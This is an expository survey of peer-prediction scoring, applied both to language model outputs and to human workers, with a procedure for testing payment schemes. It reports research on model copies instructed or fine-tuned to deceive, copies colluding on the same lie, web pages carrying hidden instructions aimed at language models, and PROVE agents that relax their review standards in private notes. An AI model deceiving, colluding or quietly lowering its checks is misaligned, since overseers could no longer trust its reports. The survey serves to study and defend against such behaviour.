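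A test of larger groups of deceivers used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, a copy that switched to honesty generally raised its own score, even when there were three deceptive copies.

One objection is that the method just rewards similarity to the majority. In response, the paper reports tests on models from different families and on equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, where small experts again did better. Results were similar for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. But the failure with two deceptive copies out of four shows that this answer to the objection depends on the expert.

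In the training experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of Llama answer questions, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers with a 0.135-billion-parameter expert. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than training on the direct judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model. Since only one of the four copies was instructed to deceive, the experiment does not test whether training would still work if most of the answers were deceptive.

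### Asking whether two texts share a source

Some commercial models do not reveal their probabilities, so they cannot serve as the expert. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, instead use a critic model to judge whether two texts come from the same source, such as the same news article. This is a form of correlated agreement in which the critic decides what counts as agreement. If the critic correctly accepts 90% of the pairs from the same source and wrongly accepts 20% of the pairs from different sources, the score is $0.9-0.2=0.7$.

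Robertson and Koyejo prefer this score to Shannon's mutual information because a sample can certify only a small amount of mutual information. By their theorem, a method that only counts how often each combination of texts occurs cannot reliably certify more than about 19 bits from 100 pairs, and doubling the sample raises that limit by only two bits. Long texts can share far more information than that. The same-source score never exceeds 1, and a modest sample can certify values close to that maximum.

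Their experiments covered translations, summaries and peer reviews. For each kind of text, they instructed a model to write in about 30 ways, some faithful and others manipulative or lazy. They then tested four attacks on summaries of Reddit posts, which changed the case of letters, added tags, padded the text or inserted markers. They measured how often a pair of faithful summaries scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic summary, where 0.5 is chance. For the same-source score, this rate was 0.71 to 0.76 under the attacks and 0.77 without them. For the same model acting as a judge and given the original post, it was 0.54 to 0.67.

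These attacks changed only the surface of the text. Robertson and Koyejo did not test a writer who crams in details from the source, useful or not, to increase the overlap. They also acknowledge that the score measures shared information, not correctness. In their data, news summaries that invented a conspiracy theory averaged 0.62, close to the 0.64 for human-written summaries. The judge did much worse and gave the conspiracy summaries 0.70 and the human ones 0.23. For scientific peer reviews, the same-source score hardly separated reviews with manipulated results (0.89) from faithful ones (0.90).

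### Choosing sources for a summary

When a search engine summarises several web pages, a single page with false claims or hidden instructions can distort the whole summary. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, use peer scores to remove such pages first:

1. Split the pages at random into two groups.
2. Have a language model summarise each group and divide the summary into single claims.
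3. Record whether each page supports, contradicts or does not mention each claim.
4. Score each page on the claims from the other group, using correlated agreement with the other pages.
5. Write the final summary from the pages that score above a threshold.

The claims that decide a page's score come from the other group, so the page's authors cannot choose them. Authors earn visibility instead of money.

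In the main tests, each question had four reliable pages, one correct but very short page and two false pages, one of which contained instructions aimed at language models. On a set of real Google queries, the method answered 72% of questions correctly, compared with 25% for an ordinary summary and 39% for keeping only the claims that most pages supported. On a second set of questions, the figures were 77%, 16% and 38%.

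Jiang and colleagues then added a coordinated bloc of four pages that contradicted every claim. Scoring by majority rewarded the bloc and ranked a page with hidden instructions above the truthful ones. Correlated agreement gave the bloc scores near zero, as it does for any source that always gives the same report, and ranked the other pages correctly.

A bloc of pages that lie selectively would be more dangerous. A page's expected score is proportional to its informativeness times the average informativeness of its peers. Informativeness is the probability that a page supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one. It is negative for a page that reverses the truth, so two such pages earn a positive score from each other. Suppose seven pages have informativeness of 0.8 or −0.8, and each addresses 80% of the claims, half of which are true. By the paper's formula, if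 four pages reversed the truth, they would average zero and the three honest pages would score below zero, so no page would reach the paper's threshold of 0.06. If five pages reversed the truth, they would each average about 0.07 and determine the summary.

The guarantee also assumes that pages make independent errors once the truth of a claim is fixed. News sites that copy the same press release violate this assumption even if they don't intend to collude.

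### Replacing the peer with copies of the same model

Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, dispenses with the second contributor. The buyer runs one model repeatedly, and a critic decides which answers count as the same. In the simpler of the two payment rules, the buyer takes these steps:

1. Draw a question at random and record the model's answer.
2. Run the model on the same question again. If the critic considers the second answer different, pay −1 and stop.
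3. Otherwise, run the model on newly drawn questions until an answer matches the first. Pay the number of these extra runs minus 1.

Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, the two answers are equally common, and the model is right 90% of the time. Two runs on the same question match with probability 0.82, and the search then takes two new questions on average. The expected payment is $0.82\times1-0.18=0.64$. A model that always says yes earns zero, because the first new question always produces a match.

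On average, the payment measures how much the answer reveals about the question, not whether it is right. A model that gets every question wrong earns 1, as much as one that gets every question right. A model that just repeats the question earns more. If there are 100 equally likely questions and the critic accepts only exact matches, it earns 99, because its answer identifies the question exactly. The theorem assumes that the model has already produced an honest answer and can only alter it, which rules out this case.

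The critic receives the same reward as the model, which gives it an incentive to judge carefully. If it treats "yes" and "no" as the same, it discards all the information and neither receives a reward. Ignoring differences in wording doesn't reduce the reward and can shorten the search. But identical rewards give the critic no incentive to object when the model repeats the question.

The payment also depends on whether the critic can change its rule. In one of Robertson's examples, two models know the answer to a yes-or-no question, and one starts to report the opposite. If the critic keeps rewarding identical answers, the payment falls from 1.25 to 0.75. If it adapts to the new reports, it starts to reward opposite answers and the payment stays at 1.25. An expert that sees the source's earlier answers might adapt in the same way and reward consistent lying.

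The payments are correct on average only if the runs are independent and neither the model nor the critic adapts to earlier runs. A model with persistent memory would not meet this condition.

### Errors that models share

Two models trained on similar data can agree because both learned the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42% on one set of benchmark results and 60% on another, about twice the baseline rates or more. Models from the same developer agreed more often on their errors, and so did more accurate models. More accurate models may therefore be less suitable as peers for scoring one another, even though each makes fewer mistakes.

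More recent studies also found that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model. On 98% of questions, at least one model was right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some confident errors, but it compared them on only 46 questions.

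In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups of models could find the truth by voting or by similar methods. They took 25 answers per question from each of five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. No method was consistently more accurate than a single answer. The models were also better at predicting what other models would say, which is the ability peer prediction rewards, than at identifying what was true.

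Some of the agreement between models did not come from knowledge. When the researchers showed models random strings of characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D, some models' choices had correlations as high as 0.35. Under the same-task comparison in correlated agreement, such models could earn a positive score without any information about the world.

Under peer scoring, a shared mistake has the same effect as a coordinated lie. If three of the four models in the first example mistakenly answer Sydney, the one that answers Canberra scores −0.92. The deception experiments do not address this case well, because their false answers came from instructions to deceive, not from a misconception common to all the models.

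Agreement between models can still be useful when their errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that choosing the answer most models in a panel give can work better on reasoning problems than using a model trained to check reasoning steps. It identifies uncorrelated errors as the decisive condition. A buyer can estimate how far this holds by giving the models questions with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake.

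### When the score becomes a training signal

The equilibrium theorems assume that contributors work out their expected pay and choose the report that maximizes it. Training only makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. As in the simulations by Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, the outcome may depend on the starting point, so models that begin with mostly false answers may learn to agree on false answers.

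Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, provide some evidence on which properties of a score matter in training. They wanted to stop a model from changing its answers to please the user. For each question, they sampled a group of answers from the model, each with a prediction of how the group would respond, and used the Bayesian truth serum as the reward. If 60% of the group says "true" but the typical prediction was 50%, the answer "true" earns $\ln(0.6/0.5)\approx0.18$, plus a separate score for the prediction. After training, the model changed 4% of its answers under pressure, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

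Mytsyk and colleagues then tried other scores. The peer truth serum also worked, even though honesty is not its highest-scoring equilibrium. A variant of the Bayesian truth serum that does make honesty the highest-scoring equilibrium did not reduce the problem. They conjecture that the extra credit for rarer answers explains the difference, but they compared only four scores on one dataset.

Mytsyk and colleagues cite Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who found that voting failed, as a reason to reward surprisingly common answers instead of plain agreement. But Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested surprisingly common answers too. On a small set of very hard questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly common answer was right 80% of the time, while on other questions it did no better than chance. This is compatible with the result of the sycophancy experiment if the model there already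 had most of the correct answers and only needed to report them. Mytsyk and colleagues note that their method draws out the model's own belief, which may be wrong.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a peer score to weight training rather than to set payments. Three small models answer a mathematics problem in turn, and the last one sees all the earlier answers. The score measures how much each earlier answer helps predict the last. Each earlier model then trains on its own answer, with more weight if the answer scored low. On three sets of problems, accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points. The incentive theorems cannot explain this improvement, because the rule does not reward a high score.

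Copies of one model can also coordinate without communicating. They have the same parameters and get the same question, so they may all choose the same lie or follow the same cue, such as the user's stated opinion. The coalition share is then 1, so choosing the peer at random does not help. Sampling more varied answers hardly changes this. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the randomness setting from 0.7 to 1.0, the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases.

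Mytsyk and colleagues prove that if all members of a group follow the same rule, and that rule treats the possible answers symmetrically, the group cannot earn a higher information score than it would by answering honestly. The proof does not rule out an equal score. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* says that its theorems cover only models that deviate alone, and describes its tests with several deceptive copies as initial results on collusion.

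Agents that interact repeatedly can also drift into accepting each other's work. *PROVE* (2026) studied agents that review a peer's work and receive feedback on the outcome. If the work is right more than half the time, an agent without evidence earns more reward by accepting it than by rejecting it. Agents that had been rejecting work accepted it in 64% of the next cases after writing a private note that relaxed their standards, compared with 11% after other notes. Penalising harmful outcomes could prevent this, but the penalty weight had to exceed about 11 in that environment, and the required weight grows without limit as peers become more reliable. *PROVE* therefore trains agents with rewards for verified evidence.

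## Testing the payments before relying on them

People may not report honestly even when honesty is an equilibrium in theory. They may misunderstand the payments, expect others to lie, or notice after a few rounds that another way of reporting pays better. A buyer can learn whether the payments produce honest reports only by testing them on real people, and past trials have had mixed results.

### A laboratory game about Halloween sweets

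Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran the first controlled experiment on which equilibrium people choose. They recruited nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and told them a story in which children visit a house on Halloween. Half of the houses give out M&M's 20% of the time, the other half give them out 70% of the time, and both give out gummy bears otherwise. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays each child according to all the claims. The researchers stressed in the instructions that a child could claim either sweet and that the clown could not check.

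Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players saw the payment table and a summary of the others' earlier claims but could not talk to one another. At the end, each player received a dollar plus her average payment per round.

The experiment compared four payment rules, all of which make honesty an equilibrium. Two rules scored each claim against one randomly drawn peer. The other two used all three peers and followed Jurca and Faltings's ideas for breaking up collusion, either by making unanimous reports unstable or by paying very little for them. Amounts are in dollars per round:

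| Payment rule | Pay if everyone gives the same report | Average pay if everyone is honest | How the games ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One peer, M&M's pay more | 1.50 or 1.20 | 0.91 | About 46% all M&M's; about 5% honest |
| One peer, equal pay | 1.50 | 0.98 | 36% all gummy bears; under 4% honest |
| Three peers, unanimity unstable | 0.80 | 0.91 | Under 5% three against one; none honest |
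| Three peers, unanimity badly paid | 0.15 | 0.50 | Under 2% all M&M's; none honest |

A single claim can fit several strategies, so the researchers inferred each player's strategy from her whole sequence of sweets and claims. A simpler method, which looked for unbroken runs of claims that fit an equilibrium, gave almost the same results.

Another 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two thirds of them were honest in every round, although nothing rewarded them for it.

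Under equal pay, 32% of players started out honest. Nearly all of those who later switched strategy began reporting gummy bears, which were slightly more common (55% of sweets). In the exit survey, players said they had deliberately coordinated on gummy bears because they were more common.

The two anti-collusion rules stopped players from agreeing on one answer but did not get them to report honestly. When unanimity was unstable, more than half of the players reported more or less at random, perhaps because they could not work out what to do. When unanimity paid badly, 26% of players still ended up always claiming M&M's. The payments in the table may explain why. If everyone else is honest, a player with M&M's earns an average of 62 cents for saying so and 31 cents for lying. But a player with gummy bears earns 39 cents for honesty and 37 cents for lying, so she loses only 2 cents on average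 by claiming M&M's.

### How much the game proves

Kong and colleagues object that the task took little effort and that nobody told the players about the truthful equilibrium. The players had only the payments to guide them, whereas a real buyer would encourage honesty. Gao, Mao and colleagues accept the point about effort. Naming the sweet in your hand is as easy as making one up, so players on the flat fee could not save effort by lying. They also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so the groups being compared differed in more than how they were paid.

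Group size matters too. With three players, the peer is always one of two people, so if one of them always claims M&M's, a player who joins in has a coalition share of 0.5. Under the rule that paid more for M&M's, a player with gummy bears gains by joining once that share reaches about 0.21, so one player who always claimed M&M's was enough to make lying the best reply. If the buyer had drawn peers from 100 people in every round, the coalition would have needed 23 members. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest a follow-up that gives players new partners from a large pool each round. Until someone runs it, their result is good evidence against small fixed groups but weaker evidence against drawing peers at random from a large pool.

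Shnayder and colleagues point to a more encouraging experiment from the same year by Faltings, Pu and Tran, in which simple payments increased effort and workers did not seem to settle on uninformative reports. The task allowed many different reports, which may have made it harder for workers to coordinate.

### A field experiment in India

In the Halloween game, only the payments gave players a reason to lie. *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2020) studied people who had an outside reason to lie, which the payments were meant to counteract.

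They worked with 1,345 owners of very small businesses in the city of Amravati and put neighbours into groups of about five. Each owner ranked the group's members by income, profits and assets, and by how much their profits would grow after a $100 grant. A lottery then gave the grant to a third of the owners. The rankings helped predict who would gain most from it. The average owner earned an extra 9.5% of the grant per month, while those their neighbours ranked in the top third earned between 24% and 30%.

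The researchers randomly varied three conditions between groups:

- Half of the groups heard that the top-ranked member would receive extra lottery tickets.
- Half received payments for truthfulness. The researchers calculated these with a version of the Bayesian truth serum that works for small groups.
- Half had to show their rankings to the rest of the group.

When lottery tickets were at stake, the rankings became 30% to 34% less accurate, as people favoured relatives and close friends. The study measures accuracy by how many percentiles higher a person's actual income, profits or assets are for each percentile higher that her neighbours rank her. In groups that ranked in private with tickets at stake, the payments more than doubled this figure, raising it by 0.14, though the estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.08). Averaged over private and public groups, the gain was 0.09 (standard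 error 0.05). This falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, but it would offset nearly all the accuracy lost when tickets were at stake.

Payments did not make people more accurate about themselves. Showing the rankings to the group helped when nothing was at stake, but had no clear effect when tickets were.

The experiment did not test collusion, because nobody knew in advance what the meeting was about and everyone filled in the rankings behind a screen. Pacts would otherwise have been easy to arrange, since two thirds of the owners had a relative or close friend in their group. A lender who repeated the exercise every year would lose the advantage of surprise.

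The owners never saw the payment formula. They were told only that people who reported what they truly believed would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two thirds of a day's wage. In this case the promise was probably true, because Roth and Rigol had tested the same formula on a similar population in *Paying for the Truth* (2016) and found that honest answers maximised respondents' expected pay, given what they believed about one another.

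In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, Masetto and Ubfal reproduced the main findings from the original data. They found one minor coding error, which affected a comparison with other ways of predicting growth but not the results on payments. Collecting rankings and paying for honesty would add about 40 rupees (70 US cents) to the cost of a loan, according to *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that evaluates anti-poverty programmes.

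### Is it the formula or the promise?

Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods and concludes that the evidence for them is sparse and mostly weak. Part of the problem is that many experiments, like the one in Amravati, assure people that honesty pays without showing them the formula. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, because the assurance would work just as well with no formula behind it, as long as people believed it.

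Telling people that honest answers will pay best does seem to bring their hypothetical answers closer to what people do with real money. In one experiment in the review, people donating real money gave 44% of their earnings. People who were only asked what they would donate said 77%, but those who were also told that honest answers would pay best said 47%. In another experiment, 40% of participants voted for a donation when the vote was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. The assurance lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

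Assuring contributors that honesty pays best is risky for a buyer who needs them again. It is true only if the other contributors are honest and the theory's assumptions hold, which nobody can guarantee beforehand. Contributors who compare their payments may discover that the claim was false.

Few experiments test a payment formula separately from the promise that honesty pays. In one, people said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. They were told nothing about honesty but saw their Bayesian truth serum score after each answer. As the survey went on, they claimed to recognise fewer invented names. In another experiment, where participants reported coin flips and dice rolls, seeing the score added little to the effect of the promise. Students in a real class and a group of online workers both learned the basic features of the peer truth serum, and the data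 from both groups improved slightly.

The most informative test in the review is of the *Bayesian market*, in which people bet on whether the share of others who answer yes will be above or below a given price. The experimenters explained the payments fully and did not hint that honesty was best. Participants could do extra unpaid work to get a better look at the question, and they did so more often than people paid a flat fee but less often than people betting on the true answer. An increase in effort is usually what a buyer wants from the payments, and the Halloween game could not have detected one.

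Lehmann favours simple payments because people can understand them and researchers can therefore test them. That seems a good reason to try simple payments first, but it doesn't show that they produce better data. Players in the Halloween game used their understanding of a simple payment table to collude. A buyer who publishes the formula should first make sure that honest reporting is the best-paid joint strategy.

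### Coordination outside the laboratory

Contributors to a running system can coordinate in ways that an experiment rules out. The image-labelling game of von Ahn and Dabbish defended against this by drawing a new partner from a large pool for every image and by banning certain words, which blocked pacts to always type the same label.

Workers on Mechanical Turk discuss jobs on several public forums and review the people who hire them. Gao, Mao and colleagues monitored these forums throughout their experiment to keep participants from revealing details of the game. A buyer who hires on Mechanical Turk should assume that workers will soon share any profitable joint strategy, and should monitor the forums too.

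Leaving assessors unscored also has a drawback. Shnayder and colleagues noted in 2016 that online courses did not score peer assessors, and that students could and did submit minimal feedback without much thought.

### Contributors who learn from their pay

Most contributors will try something, look at what it earned and adjust, rather than calculate an equilibrium, so the buyer needs to know which strategies this process leads to. Shnayder and colleagues simulated the process with a model called *replicator dynamics*, using real grading data as well as invented examples.

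They took 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses and fitted a statistical model to each of 104 grading questions. For each question and each score, they started the simulation from 100 random mixes of strategies and counted how many ended with everyone honest. Besides honesty, the strategies included always giving the same grade, grading one step too high or too low, and merging neighbouring grades. The results differed considerably between scores:

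| Score | Where learning led |
| --- | --- |
| Simple agreement and the original 2005 method | Often to constant reports, even from mixes with many honest contributors |
| Four-person payments that punish unanimity | Often to nearly constant reports (tested only on invented yes-or-no examples) |
| Correlated agreement, exact matches only | To honesty on some questions; on others, mostly to merged grades |
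| Correlated agreement, counting answers that go together | To honesty from most mixes |
| Logarithmic peer truth serum | To honesty from most mixes with unlimited peers, but from fewer with three |

For yes-or-no questions with positively correlated signals, correlated agreement led to honest reporting from every starting mix of honest and constant reporters. In an example with three possible grades and eight strategies, it did so even when few contributors started out honest.

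These simulations gave honest reporting some advantages. They broke ties in its favour, left out relabelling, and ignored chance variation in individual scores. They also treated the students' actual grades as honest, although nobody had paid the students to be careful.

More importantly, none of the strategies followed a visible cue such as an essay's length. In the earlier example of graders who follow length, the same dynamics lead everyone to the shortcut if more than 37.5% start out using it, and to honest reporting if fewer do. Payments that do well against constant reports can therefore still fail against a shared shortcut.

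*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) examines which learning methods lead to honest reporting under correlated agreement. A common standard for learning methods is *no regret*, meaning that in the long run the learner does at least as well as she would have done with the best single strategy. The paper shows that meeting this standard does not guarantee honesty. For example, two contributors who always report high have no regret, because every strategy earns zero against a peer whose report never changes.

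Contributors provably become honest if their choices depend only on the total reward each strategy has earned so far and they meet a condition on fully exploiting what they have learned. Several standard learning algorithms meet both conditions, including versions of one that shifts weight towards strategies in proportion to their past success. The proof does not cover contributors who have agreed in advance to coordinate, since their choices depend on more than past rewards.

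### Whether the scores rank people correctly

A payment can make honesty worthwhile on average and still pay a careless grader more than a careful one in any given week. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) propose also judging scores by their *measurement integrity*, the degree to which they reflect the real quality of each person's reports. This is closely related to whether people find their rewards fair afterwards. Burrell and Schoenebeck used simulated graders and real data to evaluate peer-grading scores on measurement integrity and resistance to strategic reporting.

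The two properties can pull in different directions. Suppose a careful grader is right 89% of the time and a weaker one 70% of the time, good and bad essays are equally common, and each grades ten essays. All the other graders are honest and as accurate as the careful one. The chance that the careful grader gets the higher score, counting ties as half, is roughly:

| How the buyer scores each essay | Careful grader scores higher |
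| --- | --- |
| Correlated agreement, one peer and one subtracted comparison | Just under 70% |
| Simple agreement with one peer | 76% |
| Simple agreement, averaged over very many peers | 85% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 85% |

Simple agreement ranks the graders better than correlated agreement here because the comparison that correlated agreement subtracts adds noise. Averaging the subtracted part over many essays removes most of that noise and still protects the buyer against reports that never vary. If the buyer also averages over many peers, the ranking is as good as one made with an answer key, because the only luck left comes from using just ten essays.

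Peer scores can match accuracy on existing data and still fail as payments. Lehmann criticises the practice of applying peer scores to old forecasts and treating a match with accuracy as success. Those forecasters were not paid by peer score, so the match shows only that the scores would be fair if people stayed honest.

Testing a scoring method on existing data can still reveal bad scores. In one survey, experts forecast how much Australian oil prices would rise, and the researchers scored them with the Bayesian truth serum. Forecasts of 11% to 25% and of 51% or more received high positive scores, while forecasts of 26% to 50% received negative ones. No outcome could justify this order, because the middle range would always be closer to the actual rise than at least one of the other two.

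### A test procedure

The buyer should start with a pilot that randomly assigns contributors to a flat fee, the proposed payment or a simpler alternative. If contributors can talk to one another, whole groups should get the same payment, as in Amravati. The pilot must use the real payment formula. Lehmann warns that many experiments pay a bonus only to the top scorers, which changes the incentives. The pilot must also last long enough for people to learn. A one-round test of equal pay in the Halloween game would have found a third of the players honest but missed how play changed in later rounds.

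The next step is to plant tasks with known answers among the others. Contributors must not be able to recognise these tasks, and the buyer should not pay for them separately during the pilot, since that would turn the pilot into a test of spot checks. To detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 85%, the buyer needs about 900 answers to planted tasks under each payment scheme (for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). The buyer needs more if each person answers many planted tasks, because one person's answers tend to be similarly accurate. The same tasks also show whether more accurate people get higher scores.

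The buyer can then calculate what each contributor would have earned by cheating. To do this, the buyer replaces that contributor's reports with a constant answer, the opposite answers or an obvious shortcut, keeps everyone else's real reports, and recalculates the score. If the replacement often earns more than careful work, contributors will probably discover it.

Testing for coalitions works the same way, except that the buyer replaces the reports of a growing group. For the example in which graders follow an essay's length, the average scores with 100 contributors should come out close to these:

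| Contributors who follow length | Their average score | Average score of honest contributors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 61 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The groups of 40 and 61 are just above the two thresholds calculated earlier. The buyer should also run the simulation with real groups, such as classmates or colleagues. Their members often work on the same tasks, so they are scored against each other more often than members of a random group of the same size.

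The buyer can measure how much luck the peer draw adds by keeping all the reports fixed, redrawing the peers a thousand times and recording how much each person's score varies. For the careful grader with ten essays and a large pool of peers, the standard deviation under correlated agreement is about 0.19 with one peer and one subtracted comparison per essay. That is more than the 0.15 difference between her expected score and the weaker grader's. Averaging the subtracted part reduces the standard deviation to 0.10, and using four peers per essay as well reduces it to 0.05. These figures cover only the luck of the peer draw, and the buyer has to resample the tasks too to include the luck of which tasks a person received.

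Finally, the buyer should look for people who agree with each other more than they agree with everyone else. Checking every pair this way would flag many honest ones. Suppose honest pairs agree on 80% of tasks. An honest pair that shares 40 tasks has less than a 1% chance of agreeing on at least 38 of them. But 100 contributors form 4,950 pairs, so if every pair shared 40 tasks, about 39 honest pairs would agree this often by chance. The buyer should instead test groups they had a reason to suspect beforehand, such as accounts that joined on the same day, and compare their agreement with that of many randomly chosen groups that did the same tasks.

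Shared mistakes on the planted tasks are stronger evidence of coordination than shared correct answers. If two graders are each right 89% of the time and err independently, they will both be wrong on only about one task in 80. A pact or copying is the likely cause if graders share mistakes more often than that within only one group, but if people throughout the pool make the same mistakes, the buyer should look for a misleading cue in the task.
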